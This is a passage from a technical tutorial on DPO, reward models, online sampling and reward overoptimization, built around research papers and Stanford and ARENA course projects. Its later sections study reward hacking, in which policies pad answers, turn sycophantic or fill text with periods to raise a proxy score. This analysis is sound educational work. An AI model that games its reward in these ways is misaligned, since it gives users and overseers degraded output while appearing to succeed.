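*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* explains the rule and many of the exceptions. The researchers trained pairs of models from the same starting network, with the same data and loss, so the models in each pair differed only in how they computed the reward. The table gives average accuracies for six starting networks of 1 to 8 billion parameters.

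| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (general chat) | Held-out pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Math and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Held-out pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Math from another source | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

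The implicit reward does not always generalize worse than the explicit reward model. It does badly when familiar content is reworded, but on a new subject it does as well or better, although both score close to chance there after training on RewardMATH.

A smaller experiment shows the weakness clearly. The researchers trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer four responses that agree with a statement over four that disagree. Both kinds of model ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models stayed at 100% accuracy, while the implicit ones fell to about 2%. Guessing would get 50%, so the implicit models ranked almost all the paraphrases backwards.

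An explicit reward model can generalize from one response to a similar one in cases where DPO's implicit reward doesn't. Suppose a model answers "Yes" with probability 40%, "No" 30%, "Sure" 20% and "Nope" 10%, and DPO trains it to prefer "Yes" to "No". If training changes only the scores of those two words, raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1, "Yes" rises to 73% and "No" falls to 7%. "Sure" and "Nope" each lose a third of their probability. The log-ratio of new to old probability is therefore equal for both, so they get the same implicit reward, even though one means yes and the other no. An explicit reward model scores the internal vector that the network produces after reading the response. If the vector for "Sure" resembles the one for "Yes", raising the score of "Yes" raises the score of "Sure" too.

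The tie is exact only for one-word responses with the internal vectors held fixed, which is the case the proof covers. In longer responses, making the chosen words more likely can reduce the probability of their synonyms more than that of their opposites, which would explain the reversed rankings.

The researchers also tested a popular alternative explanation, that the implicit reward performs worse because the same network has to write good answers as well as recognize them. They trained models to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. The implicit reward identified valid routes with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model, even though the same language model could not produce a single valid route. A student's DPO model may therefore rank answers well without being able to write them.

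More recent evidence supports the explicit model for general chat. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) trained explicit and implicit reward models from the same small Pythia models on Anthropic's prompts. A larger reward model supplied the labels, so the true preference probabilities were known. The explicit models estimated those probabilities more accurately and were better at picking the best and worst of 2 to 16 sampled responses.

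When Zhang and colleagues flipped labels at random, the implicit reward model memorized them, while the explicit one did no better than chance. They attribute this to the size of the output layers. With internal vectors of 2,560 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a scoring head has 2,560 weights and a language model's output layer has 128 million. Such memorization may also explain part of the large gap between training and held-out accuracy that the EPFL team found in 2024.

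The Pythia comparison may overstate the gap. The labels came from an explicit reward model, so another explicit model may learn those preferences more easily. Both kinds of model also used the same learning rate, whereas Lin and colleagues got their best results with a rate five times higher for the explicit model than for DPO. Separate tuning may be one reason they found a near tie on familiar data.

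Public models show a gap as well. On the RMGAP test, Zhou and Li measured a pairwise accuracy of 62.7% for Tülu 3's 8-billion-parameter reward model and 55.4% for the DPO model built on the same Llama network. They tested both models as released, so other differences in training may explain some of the gap.

### Which lessons need a second network

Students can learn much of what training a reward model teaches from questions added to a DPO assignment. They can measure the implicit reward's held-out accuracy, edit one feature of a response at a time to see how the reward changes, run best-of-n, explain why scores for different prompts aren't comparable, and compare two DPO runs that differ only in random seed. The best addition is probably a paraphrase test, in which students rewrite twenty held-out pairs without changing their meaning and check whether the implicit reward still ranks the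 responses in each pair correctly. It may well fail to, which would show students that high accuracy can depend on particular words.

A student needs to train a separate reward model on the same pairs to find out why a DPO model misranks paraphrases. If the reward model ranks them correctly, the labels were good enough and the problem lies in how DPO computes its reward. If both models fail, the data are more likely the cause.

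A separate reward model is also better for scoring the policy's own samples. DPO's implicit reward is high for any output that training has made the policy more likely to produce, including bad outputs. A separate model doesn't pick up the policy's errors, although it can learn errors from the preference labels.

Comparing learned and true return, as in CS234, requires a reward that stays fixed while the policy changes. A frozen copy of a DPO model and its reference could provide one, but the policy being trained would then be a third network, which removes most of DPO's simplicity. This implicit reward may also be less effective for training than an explicit reward model. Lin and colleagues used each kind of reward to label new responses for two more rounds of DPO on Gemma 2B. The model's win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with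 the explicit reward and to 11.1% with the implicit one.

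## Sampling from the current model, and exploration

A reward model can score responses that no labeler has seen, but a policy must generate them first. In a DPO exercise, the policy generates no responses during training. Archit Sharma, a co-inventor of DPO, identifies this as the method's weak point in *The Post-Training Frontier*, a guest lecture for Stanford's CS224R. Sharma writes that DPO is simple and effective but "does not leverage online data".

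"Online data" can refer to on-policy sampling, fresh labels or exploration. On-policy sampling means generating responses with the current policy. Fresh labels are new judgments of those responses by a person, a program or another model. Exploration means deliberately searching for responses that the policy rarely gives, in case some of them are good. PPO and RLOO sample from the policy and get a new score for every response, but they find rare responses only by chance.

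### Two policies with the same DPO loss

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, and every preference pair compares A with B. The table gives the reference model's probabilities and those of two policies that training might produce.

| | A | B | C | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Policy P | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
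| Policy Q | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.91 | 1.83 |

P and Q both make A eight times as probable as B. The gap between the two log-ratios is therefore ln 8, or 2.08, for both policies. With a beta of 0.1, both have a DPO loss of 0.595, so minimizing the loss doesn't favor either one. Where a real network ends up depends on how its updates to A and B change the probability of C.

The two policies are easy to tell apart by sampling, since in 100 responses P produces C about 10 times and Q about 91 times. The KL penalty in reinforcement learning also distinguishes them, because the algorithm estimates it from the policy's own samples. At a beta of 0.1, the penalty is 0.031 for P and 0.183 for Q.

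Estimating the KL divergence from the reference model requires samples from the policy but no preference labels. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) introduces HyPO, which trains on offline pairs with the DPO loss and uses samples from the policy only to estimate a KL penalty. HyPO did better than DPO at summarization and general chat, without a reward model. The paper's theory explains this result in terms of coverage, meaning how well the data represent the responses a policy might give. Offline methods like DPO need data that cover every response a policy could move toward, while online reinforcement learning needs coverage only of policies close to the reference model, because the sampled penalty keeps the policy close to that model.

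Sampling shows that Q mostly writes C, but it doesn't show whether C is good. By the formula for the optimal policy, P is optimal if C's reward is 0.15 above B's, and Q is optimal if it is 0.60 above. A's reward is 0.21 above B's in both cases, and the pairs can establish only that difference. A reward model trained on those pairs has to extrapolate C's score from its resemblance to A and B. If it scores C 0.60 above B and people dislike C, reinforcement learning will move the policy toward Q, and sampling more responses won't correct the mistake.

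### Labels for the policy's own responses

Online DPO keeps the DPO loss but replaces the fixed dataset with responses from the current policy. At each step, the policy generates two or more responses to a prompt, a judge picks a better and a worse response, and a DPO update on that pair changes the policy before it generates again. The judge can be a person, a chatbot, a program or a reward model. Online DPO may still need a separate reward model, but it doesn't need PPO's value network or advantages.

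If training has reached Q, about 83 of every 100 pairs sampled from Q will contain C twice, 15 will compare C with A, and 2 will compare C with B. If the judge prefers A and B to C, those 17 comparisons lower C's probability, so the policy's most frequent mistake is also corrected most often.

The opposite mistake is harder to correct. If C is the best response but the policy gives it a probability of 0.001, a batch of eight samples will contain C less than 1% of the time, so the judge will almost never evaluate it.

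The source of the judgments also matters. A person who reads C, or a program that checks its arithmetic, adds information that the original pairs lacked. A reward model trained only on A and B gives C the same estimated score every time C comes up. Some experiments that compare DPO with online methods give the online method a better judge as well as newer responses, so their results can't be credited to sampling alone.

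### Looking for rare responses

In RLOO, as in GRPO, a group of equal scores provides no training signal, which becomes a problem when good responses are rare. If a policy solves a puzzle in 1% of its attempts and every wrong answer gets the same score, a group of eight attempts provides no signal 92% of the time because all eight fail. Raising the sampling temperature makes the attempts more varied, but most of the extra variety may be useless.

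An exploration bonus changes what the policy is trying to do. In *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) add one term to the loss of online DPO:

$$\min_\theta\;\; \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The new term lowers the probability of responses that the reference model typically gives, which leaves more probability for other responses. In the example, the term averages -1.37 for P and -3.22 for Q. The two policies tie on the DPO loss, so any positive $\alpha$ favors Q, even though the KL penalty favors P.

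That is sensible only if someone labels Q's responses. If C turns out to be bad, the new comparisons soon outweigh a small bonus, and if C is good, the policy has found a good response that the original pairs would never have revealed. If a student added the bonus to ordinary offline DPO, the policy would drift toward unlabeled responses with no new labels to correct it. Even with labels, a language model has vastly more than three possible responses, and most of the rare ones are nonsense. Stanford CS224R offered exploration as an optional extension in its 2025 project, and suggested bonuses for novelty or uncertainty, or a search among responses that differ in meaning.

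### Comparisons from 2024

Offline DPO did worse in the first large comparisons. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) proved that any policy the two-stage pipeline can learn from a dataset is also a solution for DPO, but that DPO has additional solutions that favor responses outside the data. They also compared the methods on dialogue and competitive programming, and PPO did better in every test. Their PPO model with 34 billion parameters solved 22.4% of the problems in CodeContest when it could submit ten of 1,000 attempts per problem. AlphaCode, an earlier system with 41 billion parameters, solved 16.4%.

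Two things besides sampling may have contributed to PPO's results. The researchers had worked out which adjustments PPO needed, including large batches, normalized advantages and a reference model that is slowly updated toward the policy, while earlier comparisons may have used weaker versions of PPO. In the programming tasks, test cases also gave an accurate score for every program sampled during training.

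The comparison by Lambert's group, described earlier, is a closer match. In the full paper, *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained PPO's reward model on the same preference data as DPO. PPO outperformed DPO by up to 2.5 points in math, while better preference data improved instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8 points. An instructor with a few hours to improve a DPO exercise might do better to work on the preference pairs.

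In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested when sampling from the current model matters, using tasks in which they controlled which responses the reward favored. Sampling helped a great deal when the reward favored very short responses, which the starting model seldom wrote, but offline training did about as well when the reward favored responses of the most typical length. They also found that losses that lower the probability of bad responses did better than losses that only imitate good ones, an advantage DPO has over SFT even when its data are old.

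The advantage of online methods doesn't appear to come only from seeing more of the relevant responses. In *Understanding the Performance Gap Between Online and Offline Alignment Algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) compared policies at equal KL divergence from the reference model and found the online ones better. They then gave the offline method the same coverage by training it on the responses an online run had generated, in shuffled order, but it still fell short. Larger models didn't close the gap either. The offline policies were better than the online ones at telling good responses from bad ones but worse at generating good ones.

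Coverage is therefore only part of the explanation. The order of the training data also seems to matter, perhaps because a comparison is most useful when the policy is currently likely to give the responses being compared. Shuffling the dataset keeps the same comparisons but no longer presents them at those times.

### Why sampling can help without new information

If a reward model learns from the same pairs as DPO, its scores for new responses contain no new information about what people prefer. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025), cited earlier for its proof that the two routes perform equally well under ideal conditions, also investigates why they don't in practice. Swamy and colleagues trained offline and online DPO to summarize Reddit posts, starting from the same SFT model and using the same loss. A reward model trained on the offline version's pairs scored the online version's summaries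 during training, and the online version still wrote better summaries.

Their explanation is that recognizing a good answer is often simpler than producing one. In Countdown, a number puzzle that CS224R uses, the solver has to combine several numbers with arithmetic operations to reach a target. With four numbers there are 24 orders, 64 choices of operations and 5 ways to place the brackets, or 7,680 expressions before removing duplicates. Checking an expression takes one calculation. On this view, a reward model can learn the simple checking rule from limited data, and reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that do well by some simple rule. DPO has to find the policy directly, among many that fit the preference pairs equally well.

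Swamy and colleagues tested this with two-word summaries, which are hardly harder to write than to judge. Online training no longer had a clear advantage. The Hamiltonian-cycle experiment described earlier is consistent with this explanation, since its DPO model ranked routes almost perfectly but couldn't write one. It doesn't prove the explanation, because nobody in that experiment used reinforcement learning to train the model to write routes.

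The responses don't have to come from the policy's very latest weights, which is encouraging for courses. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama chat model on math with the DPO loss and varied only how often they copied the policy's latest weights to the model that generated the responses. The untrained model solved about 47% of a standard set of 500 problems. DPO reached about 54% when all responses came from the starting model, and 57% to 59% with updates every 100 steps, every 10 steps or every step. GRPO reached 58%.

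This is the best evidence for DPO among the online comparisons. With newer responses and a reliable judge, the DPO loss did as well as a policy-gradient algorithm, and an update every 100 steps was enough. So the weakness in the usual DPO exercise is mostly the fixed dataset. But the model in this experiment could already solve nearly half the problems. A weaker model might need a different schedule or produce too few correct answers to learn from.

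Other results in DPO's favor also depend on their setting. In the original 2023 experiments, DPO beat PPO on summaries, but the PPO baseline came before the adjustments that Xu and colleagues found important. Offline training matches online training when good responses are already common, as in Tajwar and colleagues' task that rewarded responses of typical length. This is probably also true of a course exercise that teaches a model to answer in Spanish or approve of cilantro. Students who added on-policy sampling to such an exercise might see no benefit and could reasonably conclude that it was unnecessary.

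### The 2025 project in Stanford's CS224R

Chelsea Finn, another of DPO's inventors, teaches CS224R. In the course's 2025 default project, students build nearly everything that a DPO-only exercise leaves out. Every team trains the base version of the small Qwen model on two tasks.

The first task is instruction following. Students fine-tune the model on chat responses written by GPT-4o, then train it with DPO on UltraFeedback. Next they train a separate reward model on the same preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss, and use RLOO to optimize a policy against it on the same prompts. This is the two-stage pipeline with RLOO in place of PPO. A 70-billion-parameter reward model from Nvidia compares each policy's answers with those of Qwen's own chat version. The target win rate in the handout was 60%, subject to change. It evidently did change, since the student team mentioned earlier as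 having trouble with DPO was aiming for a leaderboard score of 0.1.

In the second task, Countdown, a short program computes the reward, giving partial credit for an answer in the right format and full credit for a correct one. Students make their own preference pairs by sampling two responses to each puzzle from their SFT model, scoring both with the program and discarding ties. They train one policy with DPO on these pairs and another with RLOO on the same puzzles.

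The pairs are on-policy at the first DPO update, when the policy and the SFT model are identical, and become more outdated with each later update. RLOO keeps sampling from the policy as it changes. The two runs have the same starting model, puzzles and scoring rule, so a difference in their results is easier to interpret than in most course assignments. That difference could still come from the loss, the tuning or the number of scored responses.

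Students who make their own preference pairs can encounter the exploration problem firsthand, which they can't do with a downloaded dataset. On the course's Countdown task, a student who samples from a model that rarely succeeds will get few pairs that teach arithmetic. In one later report on the task, 28.5% of the SFT model's answers were correct, 62.1% were wrong but correctly formatted, and 9.4% were unreadable. If all puzzles were equally hard, about 48% of sampled pairs would be ties, and about 22% of the rest would compare a formatted wrong answer with an unreadable one, and so teach only formatting. Real puzzles vary in difficulty, which makes ties more common.

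The handout required teams of up to three students to implement SFT, DPO, reward modeling and RLOO themselves, without AI tools, and then devise an extension. Each student received $100 in cloud credits, which the staff expected to cover more than 200 hours of GPU time. The project counted for half the course grade.

### What changed in 2026

According to Stanford's course page, *CS 224R Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the staff have adjusted the default project since 2025. It now counts toward a project grade worth 35% of the course. In a student report on the new version, Kaushik and Goyal (2026) describe three stages on Countdown: SFT, identity preference optimization (IPO) and RLOO. Li calls this sequence the default in another student report, *Adaptive Curriculum Learning for RLOO on Countdown*.

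IPO is a close relative of DPO. If $h$ is the gap between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

The DPO loss keeps falling as the gap grows, while IPO penalizes a gap beyond its target, which is 5 at a beta of 0.1 and 1 at a beta of 0.5. IPO doesn't solve the problem of the missing response in the earlier example, because P and Q have the same gap and so tie under IPO too.

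The reports describe a ready-made set of pairs for the IPO stage and a program that scores the responses in RLOO. Sarvesh points out in *Preference Optimization and Curriculum RLOO for Countdown Reasoning* that this scoring doesn't need a learned reward model. Judging by these reports, the 2026 default keeps on-policy sampling, but students no longer train a reward model, sample their own preference pairs, or work with preferences people might disagree about.

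Stanford CS 224R's *cs224r final projects* lists many projects on RLOO and Countdown, including Li's and Sarvesh's. Both students trained a model with IPO and then continued training it with RLOO. Each tested on 50 puzzles, Li with 8 answers per puzzle and Sarvesh with 16.

| Student and measure | After SFT | After IPO | After RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li: share of all answers correct | 33.8% | 35.3% | 47.8% |
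| Li: puzzles solved at least once in 8 tries | 64% | 72% | 70% |
| Sarvesh: share of all answers correct | 28.5% | 36.7% | 59.5% |
| Sarvesh: puzzles solved at least once in 16 tries | 76% | 74% | 76% |

In Li's test, IPO added 6 correct answers out of 400, and RLOO added another 50. But RLOO didn't increase the number of puzzles the model could solve at least once. Each puzzle counts for 2 points in those rows, so the changes after IPO amount to a single puzzle in either direction. RLOO seems to have made the model give correct answers more often on puzzles it could already solve occasionally. On-policy sampling without exploration should have this effect, though a test of only 50 puzzles could miss a modest increase in the number the model can solve.

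The table doesn't isolate the value of sampling. RLOO started from the model IPO had trained, so it benefited from the earlier training. It also had more feedback, since Sarvesh's RLOO run used 100 updates with 128 puzzles each and eight answers per puzzle, or about 102,000 newly scored responses. A fairer comparison would continue IPO for as long, on new pairs scored by the same program.

Implementation made as much difference as the choice of algorithm. Sarvesh's first RLOO policy had an average reward of about 0.4, no better than IPO's, so online training appeared to add nothing. The update weighted each response by the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the model that generated it, and some ratios were very large. Limiting them to between 0.5 and 2 raised the average reward to about 0.6.

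Both students also tried to improve learning by choosing which puzzles the model trained on. Sarvesh started RLOO mainly on puzzles with three numbers and later included more with four, which raised the number solved at least once from 38 to 41 out of 50. Li tried four rules that adapted to the model's progress, and saw no reliable benefit from any of them. Two of the rules favored harder puzzles, but the model often got every answer in a group wrong on these, so the advantages were zero and the group provided no training signal.

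Li's most surprising result is that RLOO scored higher when it trained on answers from the original model than when the model generating the answers was regularly updated. In one run, the inference server that generated the answers kept the original weights for all 300 steps, and each answer was reweighted to account for the difference between the original model and the current policy. Accuracy rose from 31.3% before RLOO to 44.0%. In another run, the server received the policy's new weights every 25 steps, and accuracy reached 40.3%.

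The two runs differ by 15 answers out of 400, and Li trained each only once, so the difference isn't evidence that older responses are better. But the run with old weights gained nearly 13 points without sampling from the policy as it changed. It used the program's scores for 9,600 responses. For a small model on a short run, those labels may account for most of what looks like the benefit of on-policy training. Li still used regular updates for the final 500-step run, reasoning that a policy drifts further from its old responses the longer it trains. That run took about six and a half hours on a single 24 GB GPU.

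## Seeing a model exploit its reward

In Countdown, a program checks the arithmetic, so a rising average reward mostly means more correct answers. A learned reward model only estimates what people prefer, so a policy that trains against it for long enough tends to find responses that score well but that people don't like.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses "overoptimization" for the point at which further training against an imperfect proxy worsens performance on the true objective. Reward hacking is a broader term for earning a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. A policy that pads its answers because the reward model favors long ones is hacking its reward. Overoptimization begins when the padding lowers quality more than the rest of the training raises it.

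Overoptimization differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and worse on new ones of the same kind. A held-out set reveals overfitting but can miss overoptimization. If a reward model scores long answers too highly, the policy will write long answers to held-out prompts too, and the reward model will score them as highly as the training answers. Detecting the problem therefore requires a different judge.

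### What to log during training

In a two-stage exercise, a student can sample answers to a fixed set of held-out prompts every few updates and record three numbers. The first is the proxy reward, which is the average score from the reward model used to train the policy. The second is a quality score from a judge not used in training, such as a person or a stronger model. The third is the policy's KL divergence from the reference model.

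Early in a typical run, the proxy reward and the independent score both rise. Later the proxy reward keeps rising while the independent score levels off and then falls, so a student who logs only the proxy reward would think the run was going well.

A gap between the two scores doesn't always mean that quality is falling. Suppose the proxy equals true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. A response that scores 2 points above the mean on the proxy is then, on average, only 1 point above the mean in true quality. Optimizing this proxy still improves quality, but only half as much as it raises the proxy score. Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual fall in quality mainly to the policy moving to responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, longer answers may have been better throughout the training data, but that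 pattern no longer holds once answers become much longer than any in the data.

### Counting periods in ARENA

Students can see a simple case of reward hacking in an exercise from ARENA, a program that teaches deep learning for technical AI safety work. They use PPO to train GPT-2 with a reward that counts the periods in its text. *PPO and RLHF*, from arena-in-12-weeks, an independent study plan for ARENA's notebooks, requires this run and suggests a second, so that students train both with and without the KL penalty while keeping the starting weights, prompts, random seed, response length and number of updates the same.

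The formula for the optimal policy roughly predicts what should happen. A model might write 50 tokens, each with an independent 5% chance of being a period. If each period earns a reward of 1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a period at every position by $e^{1/\beta}$.

| Penalty coefficient | Chance of a period at each position | Average number of periods | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
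| Before training | 5% | 2.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 13% | 6.3 | 2.1 |
| 0.2 | 89% | 44.3 | 115 |
| No penalty | 100% | 50 | 150 |

With a coefficient of 1, the model would write shorter sentences, but with a coefficient of 0.2 it would write mostly punctuation. A student's numbers will differ because real GPT-2 tokens depend on one another and PPO may stop well short of the optimum. But the calculation shows that the penalty prevents reward hacking only if its coefficient is large enough relative to the reward.

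Exploitation is easy to recognize in this exercise because a page of periods is obviously bad text. Students know what is wrong with the reward before they start, and they can judge the result by reading it. The errors of a learned reward model are harder to anticipate, and the text that exploits them may look reasonable. ARENA's notebook goes on to a reward for sentiment, which the study plan leaves out. In *Homework 2*, from another course, students use a REINFORCE algorithm to train GPT-2 against a learned sentiment classifier, which can be wrong in ways that neither the student nor the instructor chose.

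### Measuring the rise and fall

Plotting true quality throughout training would require many human judgments, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model in place of people. This "gold" model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring one in each pair as preferred. The researchers used 90,000 of these pairs to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then used PPO to train a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, usually with no KL penalty, and tracked the policy's gold score.

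The gold score rose and then fell, and a simple formula fitted its path:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

Here $R$ is the gain in gold score over the starting policy, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the results. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty coefficient. Setting the derivative to zero gives a peak at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where the gain is $\beta d^*$. The gain falls back to zero at $e d^*$, where the KL divergence is $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times its value at the peak.

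With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the gain peaks at 1.79 when the KL divergence is 20. It falls to 1.40 at a divergence of 60 and to zero at 148. The decline is slow at first, so a student who checks quality only at the end may see an improvement over the starting model and miss that an earlier checkpoint was better. The formula probably doesn't hold very close to the starting policy, where its slope becomes infinite.

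Best-of-n selection followed a different curve, $d(\alpha - \beta d)$. The researchers chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it held in tests with up to 60,000. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of preference learning, mistakenly gives the best-of-n curve for reinforcement learning too.

One riddle from the best-of-n runs, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", illustrates the averages. A 12-million-parameter proxy picked "A sponge" from 10 responses, but picked a sentence about tornadoes when it had 100 to choose from. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to -0.34.

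With 30,000 responses to choose from, the proxy picked an answer about potholes. The gold model scored this answer 0.55, higher than the sponge answer, so the gold model was wrong too. The experiment measures how far a proxy departs from the gold model, but not how far the gold model departs from people's preferences. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation.

### What changes the peak

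Larger proxy reward models led to higher gold scores. In the reinforcement learning fits, $\alpha$ stayed the same for every proxy size while $\beta$ shrank as the proxy grew, which makes the peak higher and moves it to a higher KL divergence. A larger policy didn't overoptimize more. The 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

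More preference pairs also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 pairs did little better than guessing. Four passes over 2,000 pairs gave no improvement over one pass, but one pass over 8,000 different pairs did much better.

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) examined the effect of the amount of training data, using newer models. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold scores, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score reachable with each proxy grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Under that rule, going from 1,000 comparisons to 10,000 raises the highest score by as much as going from 10,000 to about 140,000.

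For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted nearly as well, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula. Aouad and colleagues also used best-of-n and reweighted sampled responses rather than training a policy with reinforcement learning. Still, their results suggest that collecting more labels is an expensive way to postpone overoptimization.

In the 2022 experiments, the KL penalty kept the policy from moving as far, but at any given KL divergence the gold score was the same with the penalty as without it. The proxy score was higher with the penalty, so the gap between the two scores was larger. Gao and colleagues compare the penalty to early stopping and caution that the result may depend heavily on their settings.

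A student doing the ARENA comparison could easily overestimate the penalty's effect. The run with the penalty will probably end with more readable text, but an early checkpoint from the run without it might be equally readable. Comparing checkpoints from the two runs at the same KL divergence would test this.

Overoptimization also occurs outside small experiments. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists verbosity, sycophancy and mathematical hallucinations among the shortcuts that models learn. Users of deployed chatbots will recognize at least the first two.

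### Does DPO avoid the problem?

DPO has no separate reward model, so the policy may seem to have nothing to exploit. *Suan* (2026), a paper on safety training, attributes reward hacking to dependence on a reward model and presents DPO and related methods as a response to such limitations.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether these methods have the same problem. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC, a related method that stops increasing a pair's margin once it reaches a target. For each method and model size, they tried seven values of the penalty coefficient. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset at four checkpoints during one epoch of training and at its end.

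With all three methods, the win rate improved and then declined as the KL divergence grew. Runs with a weak penalty often did best after only a quarter of the data and then got worse. The 1-billion-parameter model began to decline almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

The most familiar kind of overfitting, from repeated passes over the same pairs, can't explain the decline after the early peak, because DPO has used each pair at most once before the end of the first epoch. A better explanation is that the loss leaves the probability of unlabeled responses largely undetermined, as in the earlier example with responses A, B and C. In a small artificial task with a single preference between two paths, Rafailov and colleagues found that all three methods moved substantial probability to paths absent from the data.

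It is less clear that the decline follows the same curve as in reinforcement learning. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* calls the patterns "identical", which overstates the evidence. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in $d$, the best-of-n shape, fitted about equally well. The experiments also used GPT-4's judgments instead of a gold reward.

In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) go further and claim that direct methods are more susceptible to overoptimization than RLHF. The 2024 experiments can't show whether this is true, because they compared DPO only with other direct methods. To reduce overoptimization, Nguyen and colleagues multiply the loss by a ratio that accounts for how likely the reference model is to produce the responses, and they cap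 the ratio so that a few pairs don't dominate. They report that this helps most when the penalty is weak, the setting in which the 2024 runs declined most.

### How DPO learns to write longer answers

A falling win rate shows that quality has dropped, but not which feature the policy has exploited. The clearest example of such a feature is response length, which Park, Rafailov and colleagues measured in detail in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024). In Anthropic's dialogues, the chosen responses average 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7. From this difference of about 5%, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model trained with DPO learned to write answers about twice as long as those in the data.

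Within the first tenth of an epoch, the answers were nearly twice as long as the SFT model's, and the win rate had already peaked. After that, length and KL divergence kept growing, but the win rate did not improve. In the 2023 DPO paper, performance on these dialogues also peaked early. Park and colleagues suggest that the model quickly learned to write long answers, which GPT-4 tends to favor as a judge, and then failed to learn subtler features of a good answer.

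A student could easily miss this length bias while checking the implicit reward. The implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on the responses in the dataset, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variation on responses that the trained policy wrote. A test on held-out preference pairs would therefore have found almost no sign of the bias, and a DPO exercise doesn't require students to generate the responses that would reveal it.

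Park and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a length term to the DPO margin:

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta(\rho_w - \rho_l) + \alpha\big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big)\Big)$$

Here $|y|$ is a response's length in tokens, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. If $\alpha$ is 0.01 and the chosen response is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, the extra term is 1. The loss for that pair then starts at 0.313 instead of 0.693, and its gradient weight, excluding beta, starts at 0.27 instead of 0.5. If the chosen response is 100 tokens shorter, the weight starts at 0.73. Pairs in which the chosen response is shorter therefore affect training more.

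On Anthropic's dialogues, the win rate with this correction improved steadily over two epochs. The final model beat the ordinary DPO model, while its answers were almost half as long and its KL divergence was less than 40% as large. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) presents another variant, which shortened responses by 10% to 40% compared with DPO.

Controlling length doesn't remove overoptimization. When Rafailov and colleagues tried Park's correction on summaries, the win rate still rose and then fell, and the decline may have been worse. Researchers found the length problem early because length is easy to count, but a policy can exploit other features too. In the 2024 experiments, the implicit reward of smaller models also depended more on length. Courses usually assign small models, so students may be especially likely to train models that exploit length.

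### What a DPO student can see

In the 2024 experiments, a DPO checkpoint's win rate had little or no relationship to its loss or to the accuracy of its implicit reward. For IPO, win rate appeared weakly linked to accuracy only because larger models did better on both measures. The link disappeared among models of the same size. A student who logs only loss and accuracy therefore cannot reliably tell whether the model is still improving.

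The average implicit reward of the chosen responses is more informative because it can reveal likelihood displacement, but it doesn't locate the peak either. In the 2024 runs, the win rate first improved as this reward fell, then declined once the reward had fallen past a certain point. Finding that point requires judging the model's text. These results also mean that keeping the chosen reward above zero, which worked for the customer-service models described earlier, isn't a general rule.

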